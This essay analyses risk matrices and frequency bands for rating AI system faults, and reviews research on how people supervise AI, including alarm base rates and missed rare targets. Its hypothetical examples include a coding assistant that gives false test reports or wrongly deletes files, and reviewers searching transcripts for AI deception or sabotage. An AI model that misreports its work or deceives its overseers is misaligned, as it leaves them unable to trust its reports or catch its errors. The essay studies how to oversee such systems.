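Take a matrix whose two axes run from 0 to 1, each cut into equal thirds. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains three conditions that Cox thinks a sensible colouring should meet. Every red risk should be larger than every green one. A small rise in likelihood and severity shouldn't take a hazard straight from green to red. And risks of equal size should have the same colour, at least in the red and green cells. With three colours, only one version of this matrix meets all three conditions:

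| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High likelihood | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium likelihood | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low likelihood | Green | Green | Green |

Hazard A has a probability of 0.32 and a severity of 0.66, so its expected harm is 0.21. Hazard B has a probability of 0.35 and a severity of 0.34, so its expected harm is 0.12. Both have medium severity, but A's probability is just below one third and B's is just above it, so A is green and B is yellow. A company that follows the colours will deal with B first, although A's expected harm is almost 1.8 times as large.

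Moving the limits would fix this pair but create others like it. Hazards with the same expected harm lie on a curve that slopes downwards, because likelihood must fall as severity rises. The curve can't follow the edges of the cells, which are horizontal and vertical. Wherever the curve crosses an edge between green and yellow, some green hazards nearby are worse than some yellow ones.

If hazards are spread evenly over the grid, only about 3% of pairs with one green and one yellow hazard are in the wrong order. Ties are much more common, since 43% of all pairs share a colour. Someone who sees only the colours can be certain of the order in just 12% of pairs, those with one green and one red hazard.

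### When severe hazards are rare

Real hazards are spread unevenly. Cox's worst case uses a simpler matrix with each axis cut in half. A hazard that is low on both axes is rated "low", one that is high on both is rated "high", and the rest are rated "medium". Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain what happens if frequency falls steadily as severity rises (frequency = z − severity, where z is a constant).

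If the frequency and severity of each hazard add up to 0.75, a hazard with a severity of 0.375 has a frequency of 0.375. It is rated "low", and its expected harm is 0.14. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 has a frequency of 0.65 and is rated "medium", but its expected harm is only 0.065. Every such "low" hazard has an expected harm of at least 0.125, and every "medium" one has less. Whenever the matrix rates two of these hazards differently, it ranks them in the wrong order, so ranking them at random would be more accurate.

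Vatanpour and colleagues expect severe hazards to be rarer than mild ones in many situations where people use risk matrices, because risk managers have already worked hardest on the worst hazards. The same is probably true of AI systems, since a developer will usually do more to stop a model from helping with a weapon than from apologising too often.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested whether this problem arises in practice by building a matrix for 12 infections that blood transfusions can pass on, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The more severe infections were rarer, with a rank correlation of −0.81, but the matrix didn't reverse the order of any of them. Every infection rated "medium" was a larger risk than every one rated "low", although the "low" risks differed from each other by a factor of up to 1,000.

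The researchers found a reversal only after adding four hypothetical hazards to fill a gap in the data. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, were rated "medium", while TT virus, a real infection with a risk of 3, was rated "low".

This reversal seems to come from how the matrix was coloured rather than from banding itself. Each step on either axis was roughly tenfold. TT virus was in frequency band 6 and severity band 1, which add up to 7, while the bands for each of the two invented hazards add up to 6. A matrix coloured by these totals would not have put TT virus below the invented hazards.

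### What decade bands gain

Dividing the scale into equal thirds would be useless for most AI behaviours. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 turns and one that occurs 100 times in 100,000 would both be "low", because both rates are far below 33%. All 20 behaviours that Williams and colleagues tracked in ChatGPT would also be "low". Adding more bands of equal width hardly helps. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of 0.1 would need 1,000 levels, while a logarithmic scale needs about four.

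Decade bands put these two behaviours two levels apart. Levine's *Improving risk matrices* (2012) recommends logarithmic axes because they separate hazards better when the range is large.

Decade bands, which each span a factor of ten, limit how wrong a ranking can be. Suppose likelihood and severity both use decade bands, and a hazard's rating is its likelihood level plus its severity level. A hazard at likelihood level *i* has a likelihood between 10ⁱ and 10ⁱ⁺¹ in some unit, and one at severity level *j* has a severity between 10ʲ and 10ʲ⁺¹. Its expected harm is between 10ⁱ⁺ʲ and 10ⁱ⁺ʲ⁺². Each rating covers a hundredfold range, so hazards one rating apart can be in the wrong order, but hazards two or more apart can't be. If positions within the bands are independent and uniformly distributed on a log scale, two hazards one rating apart have a 1 in 24 chance of being in the wrong order.

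The guarantee holds even when severe hazards are rare, but it depends on assessors choosing the right bands. If every estimate of likelihood and severity could be wrong by a factor of three, two ratings would have to differ by four before the order was certain. The guarantee also requires a severity scale with tenfold steps. Money or deaths can be put on such a scale, but it is hard to see what would make one deception ten times as bad as another.

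Many organisations multiply the level numbers instead of adding them. With decade bands this is a mistake, because the levels are logarithms. A hazard at likelihood level 1 and severity level 6 scores 6 when multiplied, and a hazard at level 3 on both axes scores 9. Adding the levels gives 7 and 6, so the first hazard is typically about ten times worse, even though multiplying gives it the lower score. Adding is legitimate when each level stands for a stated factor of ten. Krisper objects to any arithmetic on ordinal scales, where the numbers are only names for categories, and that objection is right for bands defined only by words.

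A top band with no upper limit can still misrank risks. Krisper repeats an example from Cox in which one machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under an older edition of the American military standard, both leaks arguably have the highest frequency rating, so the ten-pound leak ranks as the higher risk. But the one-ounce leak happens 840 times a week and loses 52.5 pounds of fuel, more than five times as much. The coding company's high band has the same defect, because it covers both a fault in 2% of tasks and a fault in 60%.

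### Estimates near a limit

So far we have assumed that assessors know the right band. In practice they have only an estimate of the rate, which may fall on the wrong side of a band's limit.

A true rate can be written as 10ᵐ⁺ᵘ, where the whole number *m* identifies the decade band and *u*, between 0 and 1, is the position within it on a log scale. An estimate *k* times too high adds log₁₀ *k* to the exponent, so it leaves the band if *u* is at least 1 − log₁₀ *k*. If true rates are spread evenly on a log scale, the chance of this is log₁₀ *k*, for any *k* up to 10. The chance is the same for estimates that are too low by a factor of *k*. If each band instead spans a factor of *w*, the chance is log₁₀ *k* / log₁₀ *w*, for any *k* up to *w*.

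| Estimate wrong by a factor of | Chance of the wrong band: fivefold bands | Decade bands | Hundredfold bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 25% | 18% | 9% |
| 2 | 43% | 30% | 15% |
| 3 | 68% | 48% | 24% |
| 5 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

If each band spans a factor of ten, an assessor whose estimates are typically wrong by a factor of three will choose the wrong band about half the time. Wider bands reduce these errors but are less informative.

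OpenAI's forecasts did somewhat better than that. Of the eight GPT-5.4 forecasts that differed most from the old rate, all but the one for calculator hacking were in the right decade band. Using bands would also have prevented one false reassurance. OpenAI wrongly forecast that made-up facts would fall by half, but the old rate, the forecast and the real rate were all between 100 and 1,000 per 100,000 answers, so the band would not have changed.

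Which side of a limit a risk falls on can greatly affect cost. In ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, moving a borderline hazard from the strictest level to the next one down can halve the development effort, according to Krisper. The level depends partly on how often drivers meet the dangerous situation. The standard's examples include "a few times a year" and "once a month or more often", and Krisper asks where the border between them lies. A manufacturer that wants the less demanding level has a reason to argue for the lower frequency category.

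Numerical estimates can also lead a company to make the wrong decision near a limit. Suppose the coding company delays any release with a deletion rate above 1%. If the true rate is 1.2%, the company would wrongly go ahead whether it had estimated "0.8%" or "medium". But someone who reads "0.8%, probably between 0.5% and 1.3%" can see that the decision was close. The company could convey much of this in bands by writing "medium, possibly high", if its rules allow it to name more than one.

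### Many uses of the same system

A low rate can still produce many cases. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 1 in 100,000 conversations and has a million conversations a day, it will do so about ten times a day. In a pilot with 1,000 conversations, the chance of seeing at least one case is about 1%. The band is the same for the pilot and the full service because it describes the rate per conversation.

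When behaviours share a unit of exposure, greater use multiplies their expected numbers equally, so their order stays the same. When the units differ, the order can change. Suppose an agent sends 1 in 1,000 payments to the wrong person and misquotes a price in 1 in 100,000 messages. With 5,000 payments and 10 million messages a day, the expected numbers are five wrong payments and 100 wrong prices, so the behaviour in the lower band happens 20 times as often. A company could avoid ranking the two in the wrong order by rating the expected number of cases in a year, though it would have to update the ratings as use grew.

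Clustering changes when cases happen, but not their average number. If the ten daily cases of bad advice are independent, the chance of a day without any is about 1 in 22,000. If they instead come in independent bursts of 100, perhaps because a website has published a prompt that triggers the fault, the average is still ten a day, but a burst happens only about once every ten days, and about half of all weeks have no cases. A developer that made a change and then watched for a week could easily believe it had fixed the problem.

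Bursts can also do more damage than the same number of cases spread over time. Suppose an agent deletes customers' files and the support team can restore ten accounts a day. Ten deletions a day are a nuisance, but 100 in one morning every ten days leave some customers waiting more than a week, even though the rate and frequency band are the same. AI systems may be especially prone to bursts, because millions of copies of one model can respond in the same way to the same trigger.

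### Adding several "low" behaviours

Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard that lists "risks cannot be aggregated" among the limitations of risk matrices, meaning that no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one. This is true when the bands are only words, because adding "low" to "low" doesn't give a number.

When the bands have limits, several low risks can add up to a medium or high one. Suppose the coding assistant has ten faults, each occurring in 0.01% to 0.1% of tasks. Their rates add up to between 0.1% and 1%, which is the company's medium band. With 30 such faults, the total is between 0.3% and 3%, so it could be high even though the assessors rated every fault "low".

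The rates must also use the same unit of exposure, since a rate per message can't be added to a rate per conversation. The assessors have to decide whether they want the number of faults or the share of tasks affected. The number is the same whether or not the ten faults occur together, but the share is no more than 0.1% if they always occur together, and could be up to 1% if they never do. If the faults differ in severity, the company will want the total expected harm, which also requires limits on the severity bands.

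Without such a total, a company can lower its ratings by dividing up its behaviours. The assistant wrongly deletes files in about 0.4% of test tasks, which is in the medium band. Suppose the company reports deletions of source code, settings, documents, images and test data separately, and each type accounts for a fifth of the deletions. The report will then list five behaviours at about 0.08%, all rated low, although the assistant deletes as many files as before.

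### Choosing what to fix

Cox argues that organisations can't allocate resources well using the categories in a risk matrix. One reason is that a large improvement can leave the band unchanged. If engineers reduce a fault from 0.9% to 0.11% of tasks, they prevent 790 faults in every 100,000 tasks, but the label stays at "medium". Reducing it from 0.11% to 0.09% prevents only 20 more, yet changes the label to "low". A manager who rewards changes of band will therefore reward the smaller improvement.

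Ranked lists have another weakness, even when they are based on exact numbers. In *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (2009), Cox shows that working down a list of priorities can conflict with choosing the best set of measures when their uncertain benefits are correlated. Suppose the two highest-ranked fixes for file deletion both depend on the same guess about the cause. If the guess is wrong, neither will work. A company that can afford two fixes and wants to be fairly sure of some improvement may do better to replace one of them with a lower-ranked fix that depends on a different guess.

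### What the defenders say

Talbot (2017), who helped build a risk-assessment platform that includes matrices, accepts Cox's points but thinks they apply mostly to matrices used on their own. He sees a matrix as a way to sort a long list and start a discussion, so it rarely matters whether a risk comes third or fourth. He thinks managers should choose what to fix by comparing costs and benefits. In his example, the risk of someone slipping on water from a leaking pipe is low, but a plumber costs so little that the organisation should repair the pipe anyway. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* likewise recommends using matrices to direct attention to the most significant issues.

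This is a reasonable defence of a decade grid, where a large gap between ratings reflects a real difference in risk. It is weaker for a grid of equal thirds, which can rank risks worse than random. If screening with such a grid puts the larger risks in the bottom category, people may never discuss them.

Talbot also expects independent teams to reach similar ratings if the organisation defines its risks and levels well. But in a study of public leisure activities, *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) found that assessors could rate the same hazard very differently, even after long reflection. They trace the differences to people's beliefs and worldviews, which better definitions might not change. However, the assessors would probably also disagree if they gave numbers.

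Critics and defenders of risk matrices disagree most about the alternative to them. Vatanpour and colleagues don't want to abandon matrices, and they offer no replacement for cases where nobody knows the frequency. They want matrices to inform decisions but not determine them. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, had already argued that experts would be more useful if they helped to build a quantitative model. Wall's example is a simulation of earthquake damage over 20 years, built with geologists, engineers and insurers. This approach works well for earthquakes, which have long records, but AI assessors often use bands because they have no such records.

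An easier alternative to both is to multiply the limits of the bands. An assessor who has chosen a band of 0.1–1% of tasks and a severity of $1,000 to $10,000 can report an expected loss of $1 to $100 per task. This takes no more evidence than the matrix does. Readers can also add the results, scale them up for greater use and see where the ranges for two risks overlap, so it is hard to justify replacing the limits with a colour.

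### Evidence from practice

Hardly anyone has tested whether risk matrices improve real decisions. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* summarises a review of the oil industry by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, who found no published study showing that they do. In most of the 30 papers reviewed, some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones. The reviewers also found that changing the width of the bands could change the rankings. These faults are in published examples, and the review doesn't show how much harm they caused.

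The experiments by Sutherland and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison, because some participants got the same information as text. In the second experiment, people answered about 14 of 24 questions correctly with a matrix and 12.9 with text. The matrix gave a small advantage in understanding, but the researchers didn't measure whether it led to better choices.

A developer with good logs could run a more direct test. It could take 40 faults from an earlier product, now knowing how often each occurred and how much harm it did, and give teams only the evidence that was available before release. Each team would choose ten faults to fix. Some teams would use a coloured matrix, some would multiply the limits of decade bands, some would estimate numbers with intervals, and some would only discuss the faults. The developer would then compare how much harm each team's choices would have prevented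 and how many hours each team spent.

Defenders of the matrix would have a good case if the matrix teams prevented nearly as much harm as the teams with numbers, and clearly more than the teams that only talked. If the teams that multiplied the limits did better than the matrix teams in the same time, organisations could keep their bands and drop the colours. The test should include many severe but rare faults, because Cox's criticism predicts that the matrix leads to the worst choices on those.

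## Do frequency labels help people supervise and rely on AI?

A programmer who reads that the coding assistant often gives false test reports but rarely deletes the wrong file might rerun the tests every time and stop looking closely at the file changes. The company wants this result if deletions are easy to undo, because the effort goes where most of the faults are. But if a deletion can destroy a week's work, the company should worry that the programmer has taken "rarely" to mean that file changes don't need checking.

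### Warnings about known weaknesses

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested whether describing an AI's behavior helps people work with it. Their 225 participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. A third worked alone. Another third saw answers from an AI described to them as 90% accurate. The rest saw the same answers plus warnings about the kinds of case where the AI did badly, such as a note that it was 20% accurate for reviews with many exclamation marks. The researchers had scripted the AI's answers so that it got 95% of 20 ordinary cases right, but only 40% of one group of five difficult cases and 20% of another.

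People who saw the warnings did better on the reviews and the birds than people working alone, but not on the satellite images. They didn't do significantly better overall than people who saw the AI's answers without warnings, but each group had about 25 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

The warnings clearly helped people identify two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw the AI's answers without a warning did worse than people working alone, and adding the warning removed that loss. The warnings made no difference on the difficult reviews. When an AI is right 20% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a person who always picks the opposite answer will be right 80% of the time. Participants didn't do this, probably because they weren't sure whether to override the AI, as Cabrera and colleagues suggest.

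Participants also seemed to rely more on the AI when no warning appeared. This helped them, because the AI was nearly always right in those cases. But it means people may take the absence of a warning as reassurance, so a list of known failures could make users less careful about a failure the developer has overlooked.

Later studies are less encouraging. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) found no support for its hypotheses about an exercise meant to help people judge an AI's performance, and warns that showing people an AI's weaknesses may make them rely on it too little. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) points out that people have trouble telling whether a particular question fits the description of a failure. Cabrera and colleagues' participants didn't have this problem because the software put each warning on the right case, whereas someone who has read a safety report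 has to remember the warning and recognise the cases it applies to. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) still proposes telling users about a tool's error patterns only as a follow-up experiment.

A warning can also be too mild to reduce over-reliance. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) warned people about the downsides of relying on software that marks possible cancers in breast scans. Their first wording had no effect, but a stronger one reduced over-reliance, including when cancers were less common. A frequency label of "low" in a table, with no explanation, is probably closer to the first wording.

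### Frequency, danger and confidence

How often an AI fails only partly determines how people judge it. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, ran three experiments, each with 33 people, on a simulated AI that highlights people near railway tracks. Participants watched scenes of ten images and rated the AI from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, the average rating was 95 for a perfect performance, 68.9 when the AI missed someone in two of the ten images, and 55.5 when it missed someone in three. Beyond that, frequency stopped mattering, and an AI that missed someone in all ten images got 57.8.

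The missed person's position mattered much more. When the person was hard to see, the average rating was 36.3 if they were on the tracks close to the train and 81.9 if they were far away and off the tracks. Müller had told participants that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it couldn't judge danger.

Someone deciding whether to put the AI on a train is sensible to care about danger, but that concern makes these ratings a poor guide to how often the AI misses people. An auditor who judged the same way might treat "occasional" and "frequent" alike once a failure looked serious. The experiments don't show this directly, because participants rated the AI rather than supervising it, and the frequencies were shares of the images in one short scene, not failure rates over months of use.

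People are also poor judges of how well they can predict an AI. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a six-item questionnaire on how predictable a system feels, with statements such as "The system behaves in a predictable manner." In one of their studies, 200 people saw 20 examples of software deciding whether a restaurant review was positive, and then predicted its decisions on new sentences. The researchers added random noise to the software for some participants, who made fewer correct predictions but didn't rate the software as any less predictable.

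With only 25 people at each noise level, the study could have missed a small drop in how well people felt they could predict the software. Still, the correlation between this feeling and accuracy across all participants was only 0.05. In a more flexible analysis, people who felt better able to predict the software were somewhat more accurate, while people who trusted it more were less accurate. A company therefore can't find out whether its frequency labels work just by asking customers if they know what to expect.

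People may also go by the AI's own wording instead of a frequency label. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed bilingual speakers the opening words of an AI's answers to hard geography questions and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. When the opening was strongly confident, such as "It's definitely", they said they would rely on the answer about 65% of the time. On a separate set of exam questions, about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly confident answers were wrong. Multiplying the two gives about a 10% chance that a strongly confident answer would be wrong and someone would rely on it.

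GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the 15% figure is out of date, but people's response to confident language may not have changed much. Participants saw no information about error rates, so the study can't show whether a frequency label would have made them more careful.

### Missing what is rare

Even when a label correctly marks a behaviour as rare, people looking for it may miss a larger share of cases because it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

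Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one. This shift was very large (a standardised effect of −1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other things didn't reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true effect may be smaller. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed most misses to wandering attention.

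Demanding more evidence isn't necessarily a mistake. Let p be the share of cases that contain a target. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, a searcher should report a target when the evidence is at least this many times as likely with a target as without one:

(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, this threshold is 1 when half the cases contain a target and 99 when 1% do. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold at 1% falls to 1. A reviewer looking for sabotage by an AI should therefore be quick to raise the alarm even though sabotage is rare. This may be hard in practice. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, rarity also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners, who know how serious a miss can be.

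Most of these experiments changed how often targets appeared, not what people had heard about them. However, Caruso and colleagues describe studies in which people reported targets more readily after false feedback led them to believe they had missed more targets than they had. Expectations alone can therefore change how people search, so the label "low" might make a reviewer more reluctant to flag anything, even before reading any transcripts. The evidence for this concern is indirect.

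Accurate feedback after every case makes people more reluctant to flag rare cases, perhaps because it mostly confirms that there was nothing to flag. Without feedback, people in some classification tasks instead include more borderline cases in a category as it becomes rarer. A reviewer who never learns which flags were right could gradually start to label harmless messages as deceptive.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that researchers tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Detection increased only when they inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, but false alarms increased too. An AI company could try something similar by planting known cases of deception among the transcripts its reviewers read.

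These findings probably apply best to people reading stored transcripts. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that in medical screening the image stays in view until the expert moves on, as a transcript would. Someone who watches an agent work in real time is closer to the participants in older vigilance experiments, who had to notice brief signals. Even with transcripts, finding deception in a long conversation takes more reasoning than finding a shape in a picture, and few of the studies used rates below 1%. Reviewers will probably miss a larger share of cases when a behaviour is rare, but these studies don't justify assuming that they will miss 30%.

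### Reading a rate and living with it

People respond differently to a small probability depending on whether they read about it or learn it from experience. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, give the example of choosing between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. Most people who read the odds accept the certain loss, while most who learn them by pressing buttons and seeing the results choose the gamble. Across many such experiments, choices differed between the two ways of learning by an average of 13.3 percentage points when the rare outcome had a probability of 5% or less.

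A small sample often doesn't contain a rare event at all. Hertwig and Wulff calculate that if a vaccine causes a seizure in 2 of every 10,000 children, a doctor has to give 3,466 vaccinations to have an even chance of seeing one. If a coding assistant wrongly deletes files in 0.4% of tasks, a programmer has to give it about 173 tasks to have an even chance of seeing a deletion. By then the programmer may have stopped checking, regardless of what is in the safety report.

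A new user who reads "0.4% of tasks" may therefore be too careful at first and too relaxed a few months later. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes a similar pattern for stated accuracy. People who had read that a system was highly accurate trusted it more, but the effect shrank when they found it less accurate in use.

Hertwig and Wulff report that a warning also has more influence when people get it before their first decision than after a run of safe experiences. This is a problem for a company that changes a behaviour's label from "low" to "medium" after an update, because most people who read the new label will have used the product safely for months. An accident has more influence, but not for long. In one study, young drivers drove more carefully for at least two months after a severe collision, but their risky driving increased again in the third month.

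The 13.3-point shift comes from gambles for money, so we have no reason to expect one of that size in people who supervise AI. The arithmetic of small samples also applies to AI, and it matters more there because many of the behaviours that worry assessors are much rarer than 5%.

### When 65% and 70% lead to different choices

A worker can also stop checking for good reasons. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a rational worker who can give a task to an AI and then decide how much effort to put into checking the result. In simplified form, the worker's gain from checking is

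(1 − p) × V × φ(s) − s

Here p is the chance that the AI is right, s is the effort, φ(s) is the chance that this much effort finds an error, and V is the worker's average gain from finding one, minus the cost of redoing the task.

In one version, workers believe that the AI is right 70% of the time when the true figure is 65%. Take a worker who is moderately efficient but poor at finding errors. With Huang and colleagues' settings, V is 8 and φ(s) is 1 − 1/(1 + 0.4s), so the first small amount of checking gains 3.2 × (1 − p) per unit of effort, where p is how often the worker believes the AI is right. The worker checks only if this gain is above 1, which requires a believed error rate above 31.25%. The gain is 1.12 at p = 0.65, so the worker would check if they knew the true figure, but at p = 0.70 it is 0.96, so they don't.

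Error rates of 30% and 35% fall in the same decade band, and both count as "low" on the University of Massachusetts scale. A worker who sees only the band can't tell whether checking is worth the effort.

In this case the mistake does little harm. A worker who knew the true figure would still check only lightly, finding about 5.5% of the errors and raising the share of tasks done correctly by about 1.4 percentage points. Huang and colleagues also show that if a quick check finds almost nothing, the best amount of checking can jump from zero to a substantial level, and a small error in belief near such a jump could do much more harm.

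The same formula applies to rarer errors. For this worker, checking is worthwhile at an error rate of 1% if V is above 250, and at 0.1% if V is above 2,500. A worker who knows only that the rate is between 0.1% and 1% should check for serious errors (V of 10,000) and needn't check for minor ones (V of 100), but can't tell whether to check for those in between (V of 1,000). This assumes ideal workers, and real ones may check out of habit or because their employer requires it.

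### An alarm about a "low" frequency behaviour

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to enter doctors' medication orders, and the agent occasionally enters the wrong dose. The developer labels the frequency of this error "low", meaning 0.01% to 0.1% of orders. A separate monitor flags 90% of the wrong doses and 0.1% of the correct ones for a pharmacist.

If θ is the share of orders with a wrong dose, r the recall and f the false positive rate, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is true:

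rθ / (rθ + f(1 − θ))

| In 100,000 orders | Top of the band (0.1%) | Bottom of the band (0.01%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses | 100 | 10 |
| True alarms | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that an alarm is true | 47% | 8% |
| Wrong doses with no alarm | 10 | 1 |

An alarm from the same monitor is true nearly half the time at the top of the band and about one time in 12 at the bottom. The gap remains with a worse monitor, whose false positive rate of 1% makes the chances 8% and 0.9%. The odds that an alarm is true equal the odds before the alarm multiplied by r/f, the monitor's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate. For rare behaviours, those odds therefore differ about tenfold between the two ends of a decade band. If "low" had no lower limit, as on the coding company's scale, the behaviour's rate could be one in a million, and only about one in 1,100 of the first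 monitor's alarms would be true.

If the pharmacist needs ten minutes to check an alarm, finding one wrong dose takes about 21 minutes at the top of the band and two hours at the bottom. Either is worth spending when a wrong dose could kill a patient, so the band is precise enough to justify checking every alarm. But at the bottom of the band, the pharmacist will dismiss about 11 false alarms for every true one. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, note that people comply less with alarms when a smaller share of them are true.

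The hospital can soon replace the developer's band with an estimate from its own orders. In the first 50 alarms, the pharmacist should find about 24 wrong doses if the rate is at the top of the band and about four if it is at the bottom. The hospital could then tell staff, for example, that "about one alarm in 12 is real", which is more useful to someone reading an alarm than the frequency of wrong doses.

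### Words, numbers and what people do

Knocton and colleagues tested something close to frequency labels with seventy people who looked for mines in sonar images with the help of an automated detector. Before each session with the detector, half of them heard that its setting was "high", with a false alarm rate of 24%, or "low", with a rate of 12%. The others heard nothing about the rate. The informed group trusted the detector more, and their readiness to report a mine changed less when the setting did, but they were no better at telling mines from other objects.

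In this controlled experiment, people were told in the instructions that false alarms would occur in 24% or 12% of trials. Those rates applied only to images without a mine, which made up half the total, so false alarms occurred in only 12% or 6% of all trials.

Half the images contained a mine, so 79% of alarms were true at the high setting and 87% at the low one. The pharmacist's alarms are true much less often, and the results may not apply to such cases. Participants also heard the word and the number together, so the experiment can't show which made the difference.

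Research on other formats is mixed. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) describes a study in which people relied on an AI about as much when its confidence score was below 30% as when it was above 70%. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some ways of showing a language model's uncertainty help people rely on it appropriately and others don't. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) found that changing the message from a cancer-detection aid affected how well people found cancers when cancers were rare.

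These experiments don't compare a frequency band with a number. The studies of drug leaflets and climate reports did compare words, ranges and numbers, but they measured readers' beliefs rather than their actions. A trial to fill this gap would give people the same alarms with no label, with "low", with "low (0.01–0.1% of orders)" or with the true rate. The true rate would be at the top of the band for some people and at the bottom for others. Researchers would record which alarms people investigated and which real faults they dismissed, rather than rely on ratings of trust. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) found that people's use of an aid followed changes in its reliability, while their stated trust did not.

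To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the share of faults missed from 20% to 30%, the researchers would need about 390 real faults for each label, or more if some participants are consistently careless. If participants read unfiltered orders, they would need 390,000 orders per label even at the top of the band. If they read only alarms, they would need about 820 alarms per label at the top of the band and 4,700 at the bottom. The alarm-only version is practical, but it would leave out people who search without a monitor's help, who are probably the most likely to miss rare faults.
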